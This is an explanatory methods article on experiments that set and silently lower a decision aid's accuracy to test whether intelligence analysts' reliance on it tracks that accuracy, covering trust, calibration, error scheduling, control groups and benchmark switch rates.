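# Varying a decision aid's accuracy to test whether analysts' reliance tracks it

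## What the experiment does and why intelligence analysis needs it

A decision aid is a real or simulated system that recommends an answer, which its user can accept or reject. Examples include software that classifies ships from sensor data and a language model that drafts an assessment for an analyst. Psychologists often study how people use such aids by setting in advance how often the aid will be right, changing that rate partway through, and observing whether people rely on the aid more or less. The method comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It suits intelligence analysis because analysts often never learn whether a judgment was correct, so it is hard to tell from their ordinary work whether they accept the right recommendations.

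Agencies now have a practical reason to test whether analysts' reliance on an aid tracks its accuracy. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) quotes Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, as expecting "AI co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. According to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, these assistants would help draft assessments, verify findings and identify trends, while humans would still make the important decisions. This arrangement protects against bad recommendations only if analysts tend to reject them. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that the intelligence community relied on the opinions of prestigious insiders instead of systematically testing the training techniques and judgment aids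 it endorsed.

### Why an accepted recommendation is hard to score

Suppose a decision aid advises that a foreign government has not restarted a weapons programme, and the analyst accepts this. Scoring that acceptance as right or wrong requires knowing whether the programme restarted, which the government is hiding.

Accuracy is difficult to judge throughout the profession. The US office that grades samples of analytic products each year applies every official tradecraft standard except the one on accuracy, because accuracy is so hard to determine (Riehle, 2025, *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*). In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its own assessments and classed 25 as correct, three as incorrect and eight as "not yet proved incorrect". American reviewers who made similar studies from the 1950s onwards also needed a "cannot tell" class.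 Sometimes the evidence never arrives, or the wording is too unclear to score. In a Canadian study that Riehle cites, only 80% of the forecasts were clear enough. A correct warning can also look wrong afterwards because it prevented the event it warned of.

*Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman, 2010) argues that accuracy can be measured. Many analysts had told Lehner and his colleagues that nobody can know the truth with certainty, even in hindsight. They replied that errors in establishing the truth do little harm to a statistical analysis as long as they do not favour one side. They had several readers infer a probability from the wording of each forecast, then asked subject experts who had seen neither the forecasts nor those probabilities whether each event had happened. This produced 144 scorable events from ten open-source products.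 Of the 34 events that the readers had put at about 80%, 28 occurred.

That is a good answer to the claim that measurement is impossible, but it applies only to the pool of forecasts as a whole. Lehner and colleagues say they did not set out to give a definitive verdict on any one forecast. Hindsight scoring also leaves two problems unsolved when the question is reliance on an aid. A poor aid is sometimes right, so a confirmed outcome does not show that the analyst was wise to accept its recommendation. And a finished product seldom records what the analyst would have concluded without the aid, so it usually cannot show whether the aid changed anything.

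Analysts' own impressions can't make up for this either. According to a National Academies report, people often become overconfident when they get no orderly feedback on their judgments. The experts who judge their own accuracy well, such as meteorologists and professional horserace handicappers, get a great deal of feedback.

### What the experimenter controls

The experiment replaces the open case with keyed items, which are test items whose correct answers the experimenter knows. (Where those answers come from, and therefore whether the method really avoids the need for ground truth, is a separate problem.) The experimenter chooses the items on which the aid will recommend the correct answer, and their share of all items is the *aid accuracy*. Human-factors researchers usually call this reliability, but "accuracy" is less ambiguous because "reliability" often means consistency in other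 fields.

A *phase* is a run of items over which the aid's accuracy stays constant, and a *drop* is a fall in accuracy from one phase to the next. Experimenters normally don't announce drops, because the experiment would then test whether analysts follow instructions. They also choose whether to give *feedback*, which here means telling the analyst the correct answer after an item.

Reliance therefore has to be judged from the pattern of an analyst's acceptances, because a single acceptance can't show whether the analyst relied on the aid appropriately. An experimenter who knows that the aid was right on 60% of a run of items can assess whether the analyst used it in a way that made sense for an aid of that accuracy.

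The analyst's *own accuracy*, the share of items they get right without the aid, matters just as much. An aid that is right 60% of the time is worth following for an analyst who is guessing, but it is mostly a nuisance to one who is right 90% of the time. An experiment that records only how often analysts agree with the aid therefore cannot distinguish sensible use from blind acceptance.

### Reliance, trust and perceived accuracy

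*Reliance* is how much the aid's recommendation changes the analyst's answer. The simplest way to observe it is to have the analyst answer once before seeing the recommendation and again afterwards. The *switch rate* is the share of initial disagreements in which the analyst changes to the aid's answer.

*Trust* is an attitude in the standard account, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which reviewed research on trust between people and applied it to machines. They define trusting an agent as expecting it to help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you have something to lose. They place trust in a chain borrowed from social psychology: beliefs about the aid shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention to use it, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Often they don't, because an operator who trusts a system may have no time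 to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect behaviour, so Lee and See object to definitions that treat trust as an intention or an act. Their warning is still useful, since some experimenters record how often people accept a recommendation and report the result as "trust".

*Perceived accuracy*, at the belief end of the chain, is the analyst's own estimate of how often the aid is right. Unlike a trust rating of five out of seven, it can be compared directly with the aid's actual accuracy, because both are percentages. If an analyst thinks an aid is right 80% of the time and it is right 60% of the time, the estimate is 20 points too high.

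Lee and See define *calibration* as the match between a person's trust in automation and what the automation can do. Forecasting researchers, including Lehner and colleagues, use the same word for the match between stated probabilities and how often events occur. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and it can lead to misuse, or relying on the system too much. Distrust is trust that falls short of those capabilities, and it can lead to disuse, or relying on the system too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a malfunctioning navigation system take them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

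The standard for judging reliance must also be behavioural. *Benchmark reliance* is the level of reliance that would give the most correct answers, given the aid's accuracy and the analyst's own. Miscalibrated reliance is either *over-reliance*, which is above that level, or *under-reliance*, which is below it. Accepting a wrong recommendation is not necessarily over-reliance. An analyst who follows an aid that is 90% accurate will accept some wrong answers, but following it on those items was still sensible if nothing on the screen distinguished them from the rest.

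Besides calibration, Lee and See describe two properties of trust that explain why the experimenter should vary the aid's accuracy. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability over time. An analyst who believes that every aid is right 90% of the time will look perfectly calibrated if tested only with an aid that is 90% accurate. The fault shows only when the aid's accuracy changes and the analyst's estimate doesn't.

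### Why each analyst works at several accuracy levels

A simpler design would give one group of analysts a good aid and another group a poor one, then compare how much the groups rely on them. With random assignment and enough people, this shows whether aid accuracy affects reliance on average. It also prevents anything learned in an earlier phase from affecting an analyst's behaviour.

Comparing separate groups of analysts at each accuracy level is noisy, because people differ a lot in how readily they rely on anything. Suppose switch rates vary between analysts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, for reasons unrelated to the aid. With 20 analysts in each group, this variation alone gives the difference between the group averages a standard error of about 6 points (20 × √(2/20)), so a real effect of 10 points could easily go undetected. When each analyst works at both accuracy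 levels, their stable habits affect both phases and cancel when one phase's switch rate is subtracted from the other's.

Adjusting statistically for people's general tendency to trust, as measured by a questionnaire, would probably not do the same job well. Lee and See report that scores on a scale of complacency towards automation have no clear relation to misuse. In one experiment they describe, high scorers detected 53.4% of the automation's failures and low scorers 18.7%, the opposite of what one would expect from the scale's name.

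Group averages also don't show which analysts adjusted. The group with the good aid might switch to the aid's answer in 70% of disagreements, and the group with the poor aid in 50%. That gap could mean that every analyst adjusts by 20 points, or that half adjust by 40 points and the other half not at all. An agency would want to know which, because in the second case half its analysts would rely on a poor aid as much as on a good one.

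There is evidence for such mixtures. Lee and See cite several studies in which some people's trust changed substantially with the automation's capability and other people's hardly changed. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, re-analysed three experiments in which students classified ships with the help of an aid and estimated its accuracy after every item. They fitted several learning models to each student separately, and 83% of students had a clear best-fitting model. Among those students, a model with no learning fitted best for 7% to 47%, depending on the condition, and it did particularly well where the aid's accuracy had dropped temporarily and only from 90% to 70%. These figures concern perceived accuracy, so they do not directly show that the same students failed to adjust their reliance, but they do make it risky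 to treat an average as a description of any individual.

Testing the same person at different accuracy levels has drawbacks. Analysts get tired or improve at the task, and either could change their reliance even if the aid's accuracy stayed the same. Someone who has just worked with a 90% aid may also treat a 60% aid differently from someone who has used only the 60% aid. Comparison groups can supplement the within-person comparison by helping to detect these effects, but they don't replace it. One of the experiments that Strickland and colleagues re-analysed had a group whose aid stayed at 75% throughout and two groups whose aids alternated between 95% and 55% in opposite orders. The constant group shows how reliance changes with time alone, and comparing the other two shows whether it matters which level came first.

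### A running example

In a hypothetical experiment, an analyst works through 80 items, each with two possible answers, such as whether a vehicle in an image is military or civilian. Working alone, the analyst is right 70% of the time. The decision aid is right on 90% of the first 40 items and then, with no announcement, on 60% of the next 40.

| | Items 1–40 | Items 41–80 |
|---|---|---|
| Aid accuracy | 90% | 60% |
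| Correct answers if the analyst always follows the aid | 36 | 24 |
| Correct answers expected if the analyst ignores the aid | 28 | 28 |

The numbers are invented, but the aid's accuracy also dropped without warning in the ship-classification experiments. After 40 items, it fell from 90% to 75%, 70%, 50% or 30%, depending on the condition. The participants were students who received feedback on every item, which makes their situation easier than that of most analysts. A separate, smaller set of experiments has used analysts and military participants.

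The drop in this example is awkward for the analyst because the aid goes from being much more accurate than they are to somewhat less accurate. Compared with working alone, an analyst who always follows the aid gets eight more answers right in the first phase and four fewer in the second. The experimenter can ask three questions about the resulting data.

*Does reliance move?* This compares the analyst's switch rate before and after the drop.

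Reliance may fall when the aid becomes less accurate, but not by enough. If the switch rate drops from 80% to 70%, the analyst might still defer most of the time to an aid that is now less accurate than they are. Judging whether the drop is large enough takes a benchmark as well as a measured change.

The switch rate cannot show whether the analyst knows that the aid changed, so the experimenter has to ask for an estimate of the aid's accuracy or a report of any change. The answer may not match the analyst's behaviour. One analyst can grow warier after a couple of memorable errors without believing that the aid has got worse. Another can lower their estimate but keep accepting recommendations because working each item out alone is tiring. The answer may also depend on when the experimenter asks. In the ship-classification experiments, the students' average estimates moved towards the aid's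 true accuracy but lagged behind it and never fully caught up, so an analyst who reports no change ten items after a drop might give a different answer after forty.

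## Setting and changing how often the aid is right

An experimenter can set the aid's accuracy at exactly 60% only on items with known answers, because they have to choose which recommendations will be wrong. The experiment therefore still needs ground truth, but the analysts work on questions that the experimenter can answer instead of live intelligence questions, whose answers a foreign government is hiding.

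Keyed items can be photographs of known vehicles, exercises written with a solution, closed historical cases, or forecasting questions that have since resolved. All have drawbacks. Invented exercises are usually tidier than real reporting, and an analyst may remember how a historical case turned out. Results from the test items also may not carry over to the job. An analyst who keeps deferring to a failing aid on vehicle images may well do the same with political reporting, but the image experiment alone can't establish that.

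### Scripted aids and real models

Most experimenters simulate the aid. They write every recommendation in advance, and the software displays it as if a working system had produced it. They can therefore make the aid wrong on any item, set its accuracy to any level, and give two analysts errors on different items. However, invented errors may not resemble those of any real system. Scripting also becomes laborious when the aid is supposed to explain its recommendations, because someone has to write a plausible argument for every wrong answer.

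The alternative is to run a real model on a pool of items with known answers, store its outputs and select from them. The running example has 80 items and needs 60 correct recommendations and 20 wrong ones. A model that gets 160 of 200 items right and 40 wrong supplies enough of both, and its errors come with the model's own wording and reasoning.

When the errors are the model's own, the experimenter doesn't choose which items carry them. If the model fails mostly on blurred images, the phase with 16 errors will contain more blurred images than the phase with four. If people also find blurred images hard, the analyst's own accuracy will fall along with the aid's, and the analyst may have good reason to keep relying on the aid. If the model's answers vary between runs, the experimenter can run it repeatedly and keep one correct and one wrong output for the same item. This works only for items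 the model gets right on some runs and wrong on others, and those items are unlikely to be typical.

The scripted aid works better for a two-choice task in which the aid gives only a recommendation. Stored outputs are worth the extra work when the aid writes prose, because persuasive wrong explanations are hard to invent and may be much of what misleads people.

### Lowering accuracy without an answer key

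Sometimes nobody can determine the correct answers to the only realistic items. The experimenter can still make a two-choice aid less accurate by reversing a randomly chosen share *f* of its recommendations.

Let *a* be the aid's unknown accuracy. A correct recommendation stays correct if the experimenter leaves it alone, which contributes *a*(1 − *f*) to the new accuracy. A wrong recommendation becomes correct if the experimenter reverses it, which contributes (1 − *a*)*f*. Adding these gives

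new accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*f* = *a* − *f*(2*a* − 1).

With *f* = 0.3, the results are as follows.

| Aid accuracy before | Aid accuracy after | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | −24 points |
| 70% | 58% | −12 points |
| 50% | 50% | none |
| 40% | 46% | +6 points |

Reversing a random fraction *f* of the aid's answers lowers its accuracy, as long as the aid was right more than half the time. The Experimenter can't calculate the size of the drop, *f*(2*a* − 1), because the aid's original accuracy, *a*, is unknown. But reversal always multiplies the aid's margin over a coin toss by 1 − 2*f*. At *f* = 0.3, the aid keeps 40% of its margin, so a margin of 40 points shrinks to 16 and one of 20 points shrinks to 8.

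The experimenter has to choose at random which recommendations to reverse. An experimenter who reverses the ones that look doubtful will tend to pick incorrect ones, and may make the aid more accurate. Even with random reversals, the number of correct recommendations in a short phase can differ noticeably from the expected number. If the aid was right on 36 of 40 items and the experimenter reverses 12, the expected number correct is 26.4, but the actual number could be from 24 to 32.

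With more than two options, a recommendation has no single opposite, so the experimenter replaces a fraction *f* of the recommendations with one of the other options at random. If the aid has *k* options and an original accuracy of *a*, its accuracy falls by *f*(*ka* − 1)/(*k* − 1), which is positive whenever the aid was better than a random guess. For example, the accuracy of a four-option aid falls from 90% to 64% when *f* is 0.3.

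Reversing some of an aid's recommendations is enough to test whether reliance changes at all when the aid gets worse. Testing whether reliance changes far enough also requires a benchmark, which depends on the aid's actual accuracy. An experimenter who doesn't know that accuracy could estimate it from the aid's score on items with known answers, though the estimate is only reliable if those items are similar to the ones in the experiment. If the aid scored 85% on such items, reversing 30% of its recommendations should leave it at about 64%.

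Reversing the aid's answers also produces strange errors, which fall on easy items as often as on hard ones, and any explanation the aid gives will support the wrong answer. Reversed answers must stay out of live work, because an analyst who accepted one would put an error planted for the test into a finished product. The test can be run safely on copies of unresolved questions, outside the production system.

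### Choosing which recommendations are wrong

With keyed items, the experimenter can fix the number of errors in a phase or leave it to chance, and fixing it is nearly always better. If every recommendation in a 40-item phase has an independent 60% chance of being correct, the accuracy analysts encounter has a standard deviation of 7.7 points. Roughly one analyst in twenty would then have an aid with accuracy below 45% or above 75%. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, avoided this in a flight simulation for the US Navy by having the automation catch exactly 14 or exactly 9 of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute block. A fixed count carries a small risk in very short blocks with feedback, because someone may work out that a ten-item block has only one error and that, once it has passed, the remaining items are safe. Longer blocks with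 the errors in shuffled positions address this.

The timing of errors within a session matters as well as their number. In *Understanding reliance on automation*, Sanchez, Rogers and colleagues (2014) had sixty younger and sixty older adults operate a simulated harvesting vehicle. The dissertation on this work, *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006), describes the design in detail. Participants steered while a collision-avoidance aid warned them of deer. They could see outside only by pressing the spacebar, so every press was a check on the aid. The hour consisted of 240 fifteen-second events, and the aid erred on 11 of them for every participant, an accuracy of 95.4%. The errors came throughout the hour for some participants, only in the first half for others, and only in the second half for the rest.

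People whose aid erred in the second half gave lower trust ratings at the end, and lower estimates of its accuracy, than people in the other two conditions. The difference in estimates came from the older adults. In the second-half condition, the aid's accuracy dropped from perfect for the first 120 events to about 91% for the next 120. Sanchez suggests that recent errors may weigh more heavily in a final rating, or that half an hour of perfect performance may raise expectations that the later errors disappoint. The design can't separate these explanations, because the errors that followed the perfect half hour were also the most recent ones. Experimenters therefore benefit from recording the position of every error, since a single average for the session hides differences that affect people's judgments.

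The kind of error also affects reliance. An aid can miss something that is there or raise a false alarm about something that isn't. In the harvester experiment, 10 of the 11 errors were misses for half of the participants and false alarms for the other half. Sanchez set the same penalty for both, one acre of crop per error. People who had experienced false alarms looked outside more often when the alarm was on, while those who had experienced misses looked outside more often when it was silent. The false-alarm group gave the aid higher trust ratings, but an experimenter who recorded only responses to alarms would have concluded that this group thought less of it.

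Equal numbers of false alarms and misses produced different error rates because there were far more events without a deer than with one. Ten false alarms were 5.3% of the events where the aid should have stayed silent, while ten misses were 16.7% of the events where it should have warned. That imbalance may explain part of the difference in trust.

If the analyst in the running example is looking for military vehicles, calling a military vehicle civilian is a miss, and calling a civilian vehicle military is a false alarm. If the first phase contained mostly misses and the second mostly false alarms, reliance could change even if the aid's accuracy stayed the same. The simplest way to guard against this is to use equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles and split the errors evenly between them in both phases.

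Experimenters must also decide how obvious the aid's errors should be. McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2013), in *Understanding human management of automation errors*, describe error management as detecting, understanding and correcting errors. An analyst without feedback can't understand or correct an error that is too subtle to detect. Subtle errors can even make an aid look better as it gets worse, because it may agree with the analyst more often. In the running example, the analyst is wrong on 12 of 40 items. Suppose the aid's errors fall on those same items as far as possible. At 90% accuracy, the aid is wrong on four of the 12 and disagrees with the analyst on the other eight. At 60%, it is wrong on all 12 and on four more, so it disagrees with the analyst on only those four. If the aid's errors were unrelated to the analyst's, disagreements would instead rise from about 14 items to about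 18.

Putting all the aid's errors on hard items would be more realistic, since real systems probably do fail more often on them. If the errors are all on easy items, people may not need the aid there anyway. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people answered difficult items more accurately with a high-accuracy aid than with a low-accuracy one, but the aid's accuracy made no detectable difference on easy items. A sensible compromise is to have people try the items beforehand without the aid, sort the items into easier and harder halves, and put the same proportion of errors in each half throughout the experiment, so that the second phase has more errors of the same kind.

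Matching does not remove the peculiarities of individual items. One photograph might be so misleading that almost everyone accepts a wrong recommendation on it. If that photograph always appears in the 60% phase, its effect will look like an effect of the phase. The experimenter can solve this by rotating two matched sets of items, so that half the analysts see the first set at 90% and the second at 60%, and the other half see the reverse. The experimenter also varies which items get wrong recommendations, so that the same photograph comes with a correct recommendation for one analyst and a wrong one for another. This is easy with a scripted aid but often impossible with stored outputs from a real model, which is another reason to use a script.

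### What to tell participants

Experimenters have to tell analysts something about the aid, and the wording affects what analysts believe. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use of Automation*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers ran two experiments, one lasting two days and the other four. Everyone used an aid that was right 75% of the time, but different groups were told it was 90%, 75% or 60% accurate. At the start, people's expectations followed the description they were given. After the first day, the accuracy perceived by the 90% group no longer differed from the true figure, but the 60% group went on underestimating the aid to the end of both experiments.

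Use of the aid differed little between the groups, and it generally stayed the same or increased with experience. A false statement in the briefing therefore seems to distort a measure of perceived accuracy more than a measure of reliance. This is still a problem for an experimenter who wants both measures, because analysts' estimates of the aid's accuracy partly reflect what they were told, even if their reliance does not.

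Giving analysts a true accuracy figure also causes problems once the aid's accuracy changes. If the briefing gives the accuracy as 90% and the aid then falls to 60%, the briefing is no longer true, and an analyst who keeps relying on the aid might be doing so because they trust the experimenter. It is better to give no figure. Sanchez told participants that the collision system was very reliable but not perfect, and repeated this when they asked how often it would err. Even "very reliable" encourages trust, so it would be more neutral to say only that the software makes mistakes.

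It is harder to decide how much to tell participants about possible changes in the aid's accuracy. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed an experiment in which participants knew they were watching for a decline and pressed a "Failure" button when they thought one had happened. This measures how well people detect a change they are looking for, but an analyst whose software quietly gets worse after an update hasn't been told to look for one. If the study is about ordinary work, the briefing shouldn't mention a drop, and the experimenter can explain the concealment afterwards.

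### Schedules for changing the aid's accuracy

The simplest schedule is a single step from a phase of higher accuracy to one of lower accuracy. Because the moment of change is known, researchers can count how many items pass before reliance begins to shift. The experiment that Tan and colleagues analysed repeated this schedule 12 times with each of 60 people, who were inspecting phone screens for scratches. Each run began with at least 60 training items at 75% or 90% accuracy, followed by 100 items on which the aid was 0, 5 or 10 percentage points less accurate. With a single step, the effect of the drop is hard to separate from the effects of anything else that changes over the session, such as tiredness.

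Adding a recovery phase makes that less of a problem. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues used a simulated medical X-ray task in which support was perfect, then imperfect, then perfect again. If reliance falls in the middle phase and rises afterwards, tiredness is a poor explanation, because tired people don't usually recover just as the aid improves. If reliance falls and stays down, the result is ambiguous, because the analyst may still distrust the aid after its errors, or the decline may have had little to do with the aid. A recovery phase also increases the number of items in a two-phase experiment by half.

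A gradual ramp in accuracy resembles some real failures, such as when conditions slowly drift away from a model's training data. But it has no single point of change from which to measure analysts' response, and analysts spend little time at any one accuracy level. Accuracy also changes in step with time within a group, so researchers need to compare it with a second group to separate the two effects.

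Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, compared an aid that got worse with one that got better. Over 300 trials, participants judged whether an image was mostly blue or mostly orange, with a recommendation from the aid but no feedback. For one group, the aid's accuracy fell from 100% to 50% in steps of ten points, with 50 trials at each level. For the other, it rose from 50% to 100%. Trust fell in the group whose aid got worse, as one would expect, though with a delay. It also fell in the group whose aid improved, even though that group's answers became more accurate along with the aid.

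Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to regain after experience with a poor aid. In a second experiment, another group's aid started at 70% accuracy and rose to 100%, where it stayed, and that group's trust did rise. This result fits their explanation and counts against the idea that trust just wears away over 300 trials. It isn't conclusive, because they recruited the 70% group separately and no group had an aid of constant accuracy. Oddly, the 70% group's trust in the first block was lower than the 50% group's, which suggests that the groups differed in ways unrelated to the aid.

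The improving group's results cast doubt on whether trust tracks accuracy, which the worsening group's results alone would have seemed to show clearly. A second reason for caution is that trust fell in the improving group while performance rose. The experimenters did not measure reliance directly, but the improvement in people's answers suggests that they followed the aid on at least some trials while rating it lower and lower.

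Alternating the aid's accuracy between two levels takes each person through several drops and recoveries. The ship-classification experiments included a version of this design. However, alternation can change how people watch the aid.

The evidence for this comes from the flight simulation, in which 24 adults kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel levels while the automation monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch any malfunctions it missed. For some participants, the automation caught 14 of 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block, and for others it caught 9 of 16 in every block. For the rest, it alternated between these two rates, with half starting at each. The average was about 72% in both the constant and alternating arrangements. After the fourth block, participants with alternating automation were catching more than 80%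 of the malfunctions it missed, while those with constant automation stayed at a low level. Whether the constant accuracy was high or low made no significant difference.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) report this effect from two experiments with 40 people. After about 20 minutes, detection of automation failures was substantially worse when the automation's performance was constant than when it varied. They call this complacency. The Navy report had predicted it on the theory that people form a fixed view of a machine that never changes. When watching the gauges was the only task, however, people caught failures very efficiently in both conditions.

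These experiments measured whether people noticed missed malfunctions, not whether they accepted recommendations, so they bear only indirectly on an analyst reading an aid's advice. Still, an aid whose accuracy keeps changing may keep analysts more alert than one that has worked the same way for months, so an alternating schedule may overstate their usual alertness. A long, steady first phase better matches the usual situation before a drop in accuracy. The single-task result also suggests giving analysts other work during the experiment if they would have it at their desks, because analysts who only check one aid may be more vigilant than they would be on a normal working day.

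The single step is the best choice for a first experiment. It makes one clean change after a steady period, and adding groups can fix most of its weaknesses.

### Separating the drop from everything else

Tiredness, practice and memories of the first phase can affect reliance in the second. A tired analyst may accept more recommendations to save effort, while one who has become better at reading the images may accept fewer.

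A constant-accuracy group controls for tiredness and practice. These analysts work through the same 80 items with an aid that stays 90% accurate. Because the experimenter assigns people to groups at random, the constant group and the drop group should behave alike over the first 40 items, apart from chance differences. Any difference beyond chance after that is due to the drop.

This group is also needed when the measure is a report that the aid has changed, because people report changes that never happened. In the phone-screen experiment, the model that Tan and colleagues fitted implies that, with no drop in accuracy, a typical participant had about a 31% chance of pressing "Failure" by the hundredth item when the aid started at 75%, and about a 9% chance when it started at 90%. Without the zero-drop runs, an experimenter would have counted every "Failure" press after a real drop as a detection.

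A reversed-order group starts with the 60% aid and moves up to 90%. Suppose going from 90% to 60% lowers the switch rate by *d* points, and the passage of time changes it by *t* points. The drop group's switch rate then changes by *t* − *d*, and the reversed group's by *t* + *d*. Half the difference between these changes is *d*, and half their sum is *t*. If the drop group's rate falls by 20 points and the reversed group's rises by 4, then the drop in accuracy lowers the rate by 12 points and the passage of time lowers it by 8.

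That calculation assumes that a rise in accuracy increases reliance as much as a drop lowers it. The Rittenberg result gives reason to doubt this. *The dynamics of trust and reliance in human-AI interactions*, a doctoral dissertation, also found that certain initial experiences can anchor people's behaviour and leave them relying too much or too little for a time. The constant group can be used to check the assumption. If its switch rate also falls by 8 points, the assumption holds. If it falls by only 2, then relative to the constant group the drop lowered reliance by 18 points and the rise increased it by just 6. The likely explanation is carry-over, meaning that people who began with a poor aid were slow to rely on the better one. Averaging the two orders would have given 12 points and hidden this difference.

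Comparing the drop group with a group whose aid stays at 60% accuracy isolates the effect of a good start. In the second phase both groups' aids are 60% accurate, so the groups differ only in how accurate their aids were earlier. If the drop group still switches to the aid's answer more often, its members are relying partly on the aid's past performance.

An experimenter with few analysts can't always fill four groups. The drop group and the constant 90% group should come first, since the experimenter needs them to answer the main question. The constant 60% group comes next, and the reversed-order group can wait unless the agency also wants to know what happens when a vendor fixes a bad aid.

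### A complete schedule for the running example

The full version has four groups of 20 analysts, with random assignment.

| Group | Items 1–40 | Items 41–80 | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 90% | 60% | How reliance changes when the aid gets worse |
| Constant high | 90% | 90% | Change due to time alone |
| Constant low | 60% | 60% | Carry-over from a good start |
| Reversed | 60% | 90% | How reliance changes when the aid gets better |

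Before recruiting the analysts, the experimenter tests a larger pool of vehicle images on people working without the aid, and picks 80 that they get right about 70% of the time overall. The experimenter divides these into two sets of 40, each made up of two blocks of 20. Every block has five easier and five harder military vehicles, and five easier and five harder civilian ones. Half the analysts in every group start with one set and half with the other.

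The aid follows a script. In a block at 90% it makes two errors, one on a military vehicle and one on a civilian vehicle, and one of these is on an easier image and the other on a harder one. In a block at 60% it makes eight errors, two in each of the four categories. A 40-item phase therefore has four errors at 90% and 16 at 60%. In both phases, half the errors are misses, and half the errors are on easier images. The images within a block appear in random order.

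Ten versions of the script are enough to rotate the errors through every image, so that the aid is wrong about each image in one version at 90% accuracy and in four versions at 60%. Pairing each version with the two possible orders of the image sets gives 20 combinations, one for each analyst in a group. This prevents any single misleading photograph from producing a difference between phases.

All four groups get the same briefing. They learn that the software suggests an answer and makes mistakes, and that the decision is theirs. They aren't given an accuracy figure or told that the accuracy might change. They first practice without the aid on 20 images that aren't among the 80. On every later item, they answer, see the recommendation, and answer again. They get no feedback, because most analysts don't get any in their work.

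At about half a minute per item, the first phase lasts 20 minutes, which is about as long as complacency took to appear in the flight simulation. If the analysts normally watch incoming messages while they work, the test should include a message queue with the same traffic in both phases.

In this schedule the breaks come after items 20 and 60, in the middle of each phase, and item 41 follows item 40 without a pause. A pause there would suggest that something new was about to begin, and an analyst might reassess the aid for that reason alone. Rittenberg and colleagues had a stronger form of this problem because they told participants before every block that they were moving to a new location and that the aid's accuracy could vary between locations.

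If the experimenter had no answer key for the images, the closest equivalent would be to leave a real aid's first 40 recommendations unchanged and reverse 15 of the next 40 at random. An aid that had been right 90% of the time would then fall to an expected 60%. One that had been right 70% of the time would fall to an expected 55%, and the experimenter would not know which drop had occurred.

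## How far reliance should move when accuracy changes

Suppose the analyst in the running example switches to the aid's answer in 90% of disagreements when the aid is 90% accurate, and in 60% when it is 60% accurate. Their reliance then tracks the aid's accuracy perfectly, and they can expect about 61 correct answers out of 80. They could expect 64 if they switched every time in the first phase and never in the second. An experimenter who checked only whether reliance moved with accuracy would rate this analyst's reliance as perfect, even though it produces about three fewer correct answers.

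Benchmark reliance is the better standard. Calculating it starts with the items on which the analyst and the aid disagree, because the switch rate counts only those.

### The chance that the aid is right in a disagreement

On a two-choice item, a disagreement means that exactly one of them is right. Let *a* be the aid's accuracy and *h* the analyst's own accuracy, and assume that their errors are independent, so that the aid is no more likely to fail on the items the analyst gets wrong. The aid is then right and the analyst wrong on a share *a*(1 − *h*) of all items, while the analyst is right and the aid wrong on a share *h*(1 − *a*). This gives

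chance that the aid is right in a disagreement = *a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)].

When an analyst who is right 70% of the time disagrees with an aid that is right 90% of the time, the probability that the aid is right is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or 79%. It is 63% for an aid with 80% accuracy and 39% for one with 60%. These figures are lower than the aid's overall accuracy because the analyst's disagreement is evidence against the aid's answer.

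An analyst with no sense of which of their answers are shaky has to treat every disagreement alike. If they switch in a share *s* of disagreements, picked without regard to the item, their final accuracy is

*h* + *s*(*a* − *h*),

because *a*(1 − *h*) − *h*(1 − *a*) simplifies to *a* − *h*. This is a straight line in *s*, so the best switch rate is always at one end. It is 100% if the aid is more accurate than the analyst and 0% if it is less accurate. If they are equally accurate, it makes no difference.

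So this analyst should keep switching every time when the aid's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, and should stop switching when it falls to 60%. Switching every time is still the best policy at 80%, though it may look as if the analyst hasn't noticed the drop. An analyst who grew wary and switched only 60% of the time would expect 30.4 correct answers out of 40 instead of 32.

The benchmark assumes the analyst knows how accurate the aid is. Nobody can know that only three items after its accuracy drops, so an analyst who falls short of the benchmark early in a phase isn't necessarily being unreasonable.

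### Item-by-item confidence

Most people have some sense of which of their answers are likely to be wrong. An analyst might be nearly certain about a tank in an open field and close to guessing about a blurred shape under trees. Let *p* be the analyst's probability of being right on a given item. Replacing *h* with *p* in the disagreement formula gives the rule of following the aid when *a* is greater than *p*. The analyst compares the aid's accuracy with their confidence on that item, and their average accuracy no longer matters.

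Suppose the 40 images in a phase fall into four groups of ten, on which the analyst is right 55%, 65%, 75% and 85% of the time, so the average is still 70%. If the analyst knows which group each image belongs to, and the aid is equally accurate on all four, the best switch rates are as follows.

| Aid accuracy | Chance the aid is right in a disagreement | Best switch rate without item-by-item confidence | Best switch rate with it |
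|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 63% | 100% | 81% |
| 70% | 50% | any | 55% |
| 60% | 39% | 0% | 27% |

Reliance should now rise gradually with the aid's accuracy instead of jumping at a single point. With the 60% aid, the analyst should still accept its answer on the ten images where they are right only 55% of the time. This raises their expected number of correct answers only slightly, from 28 alone to 28.5.

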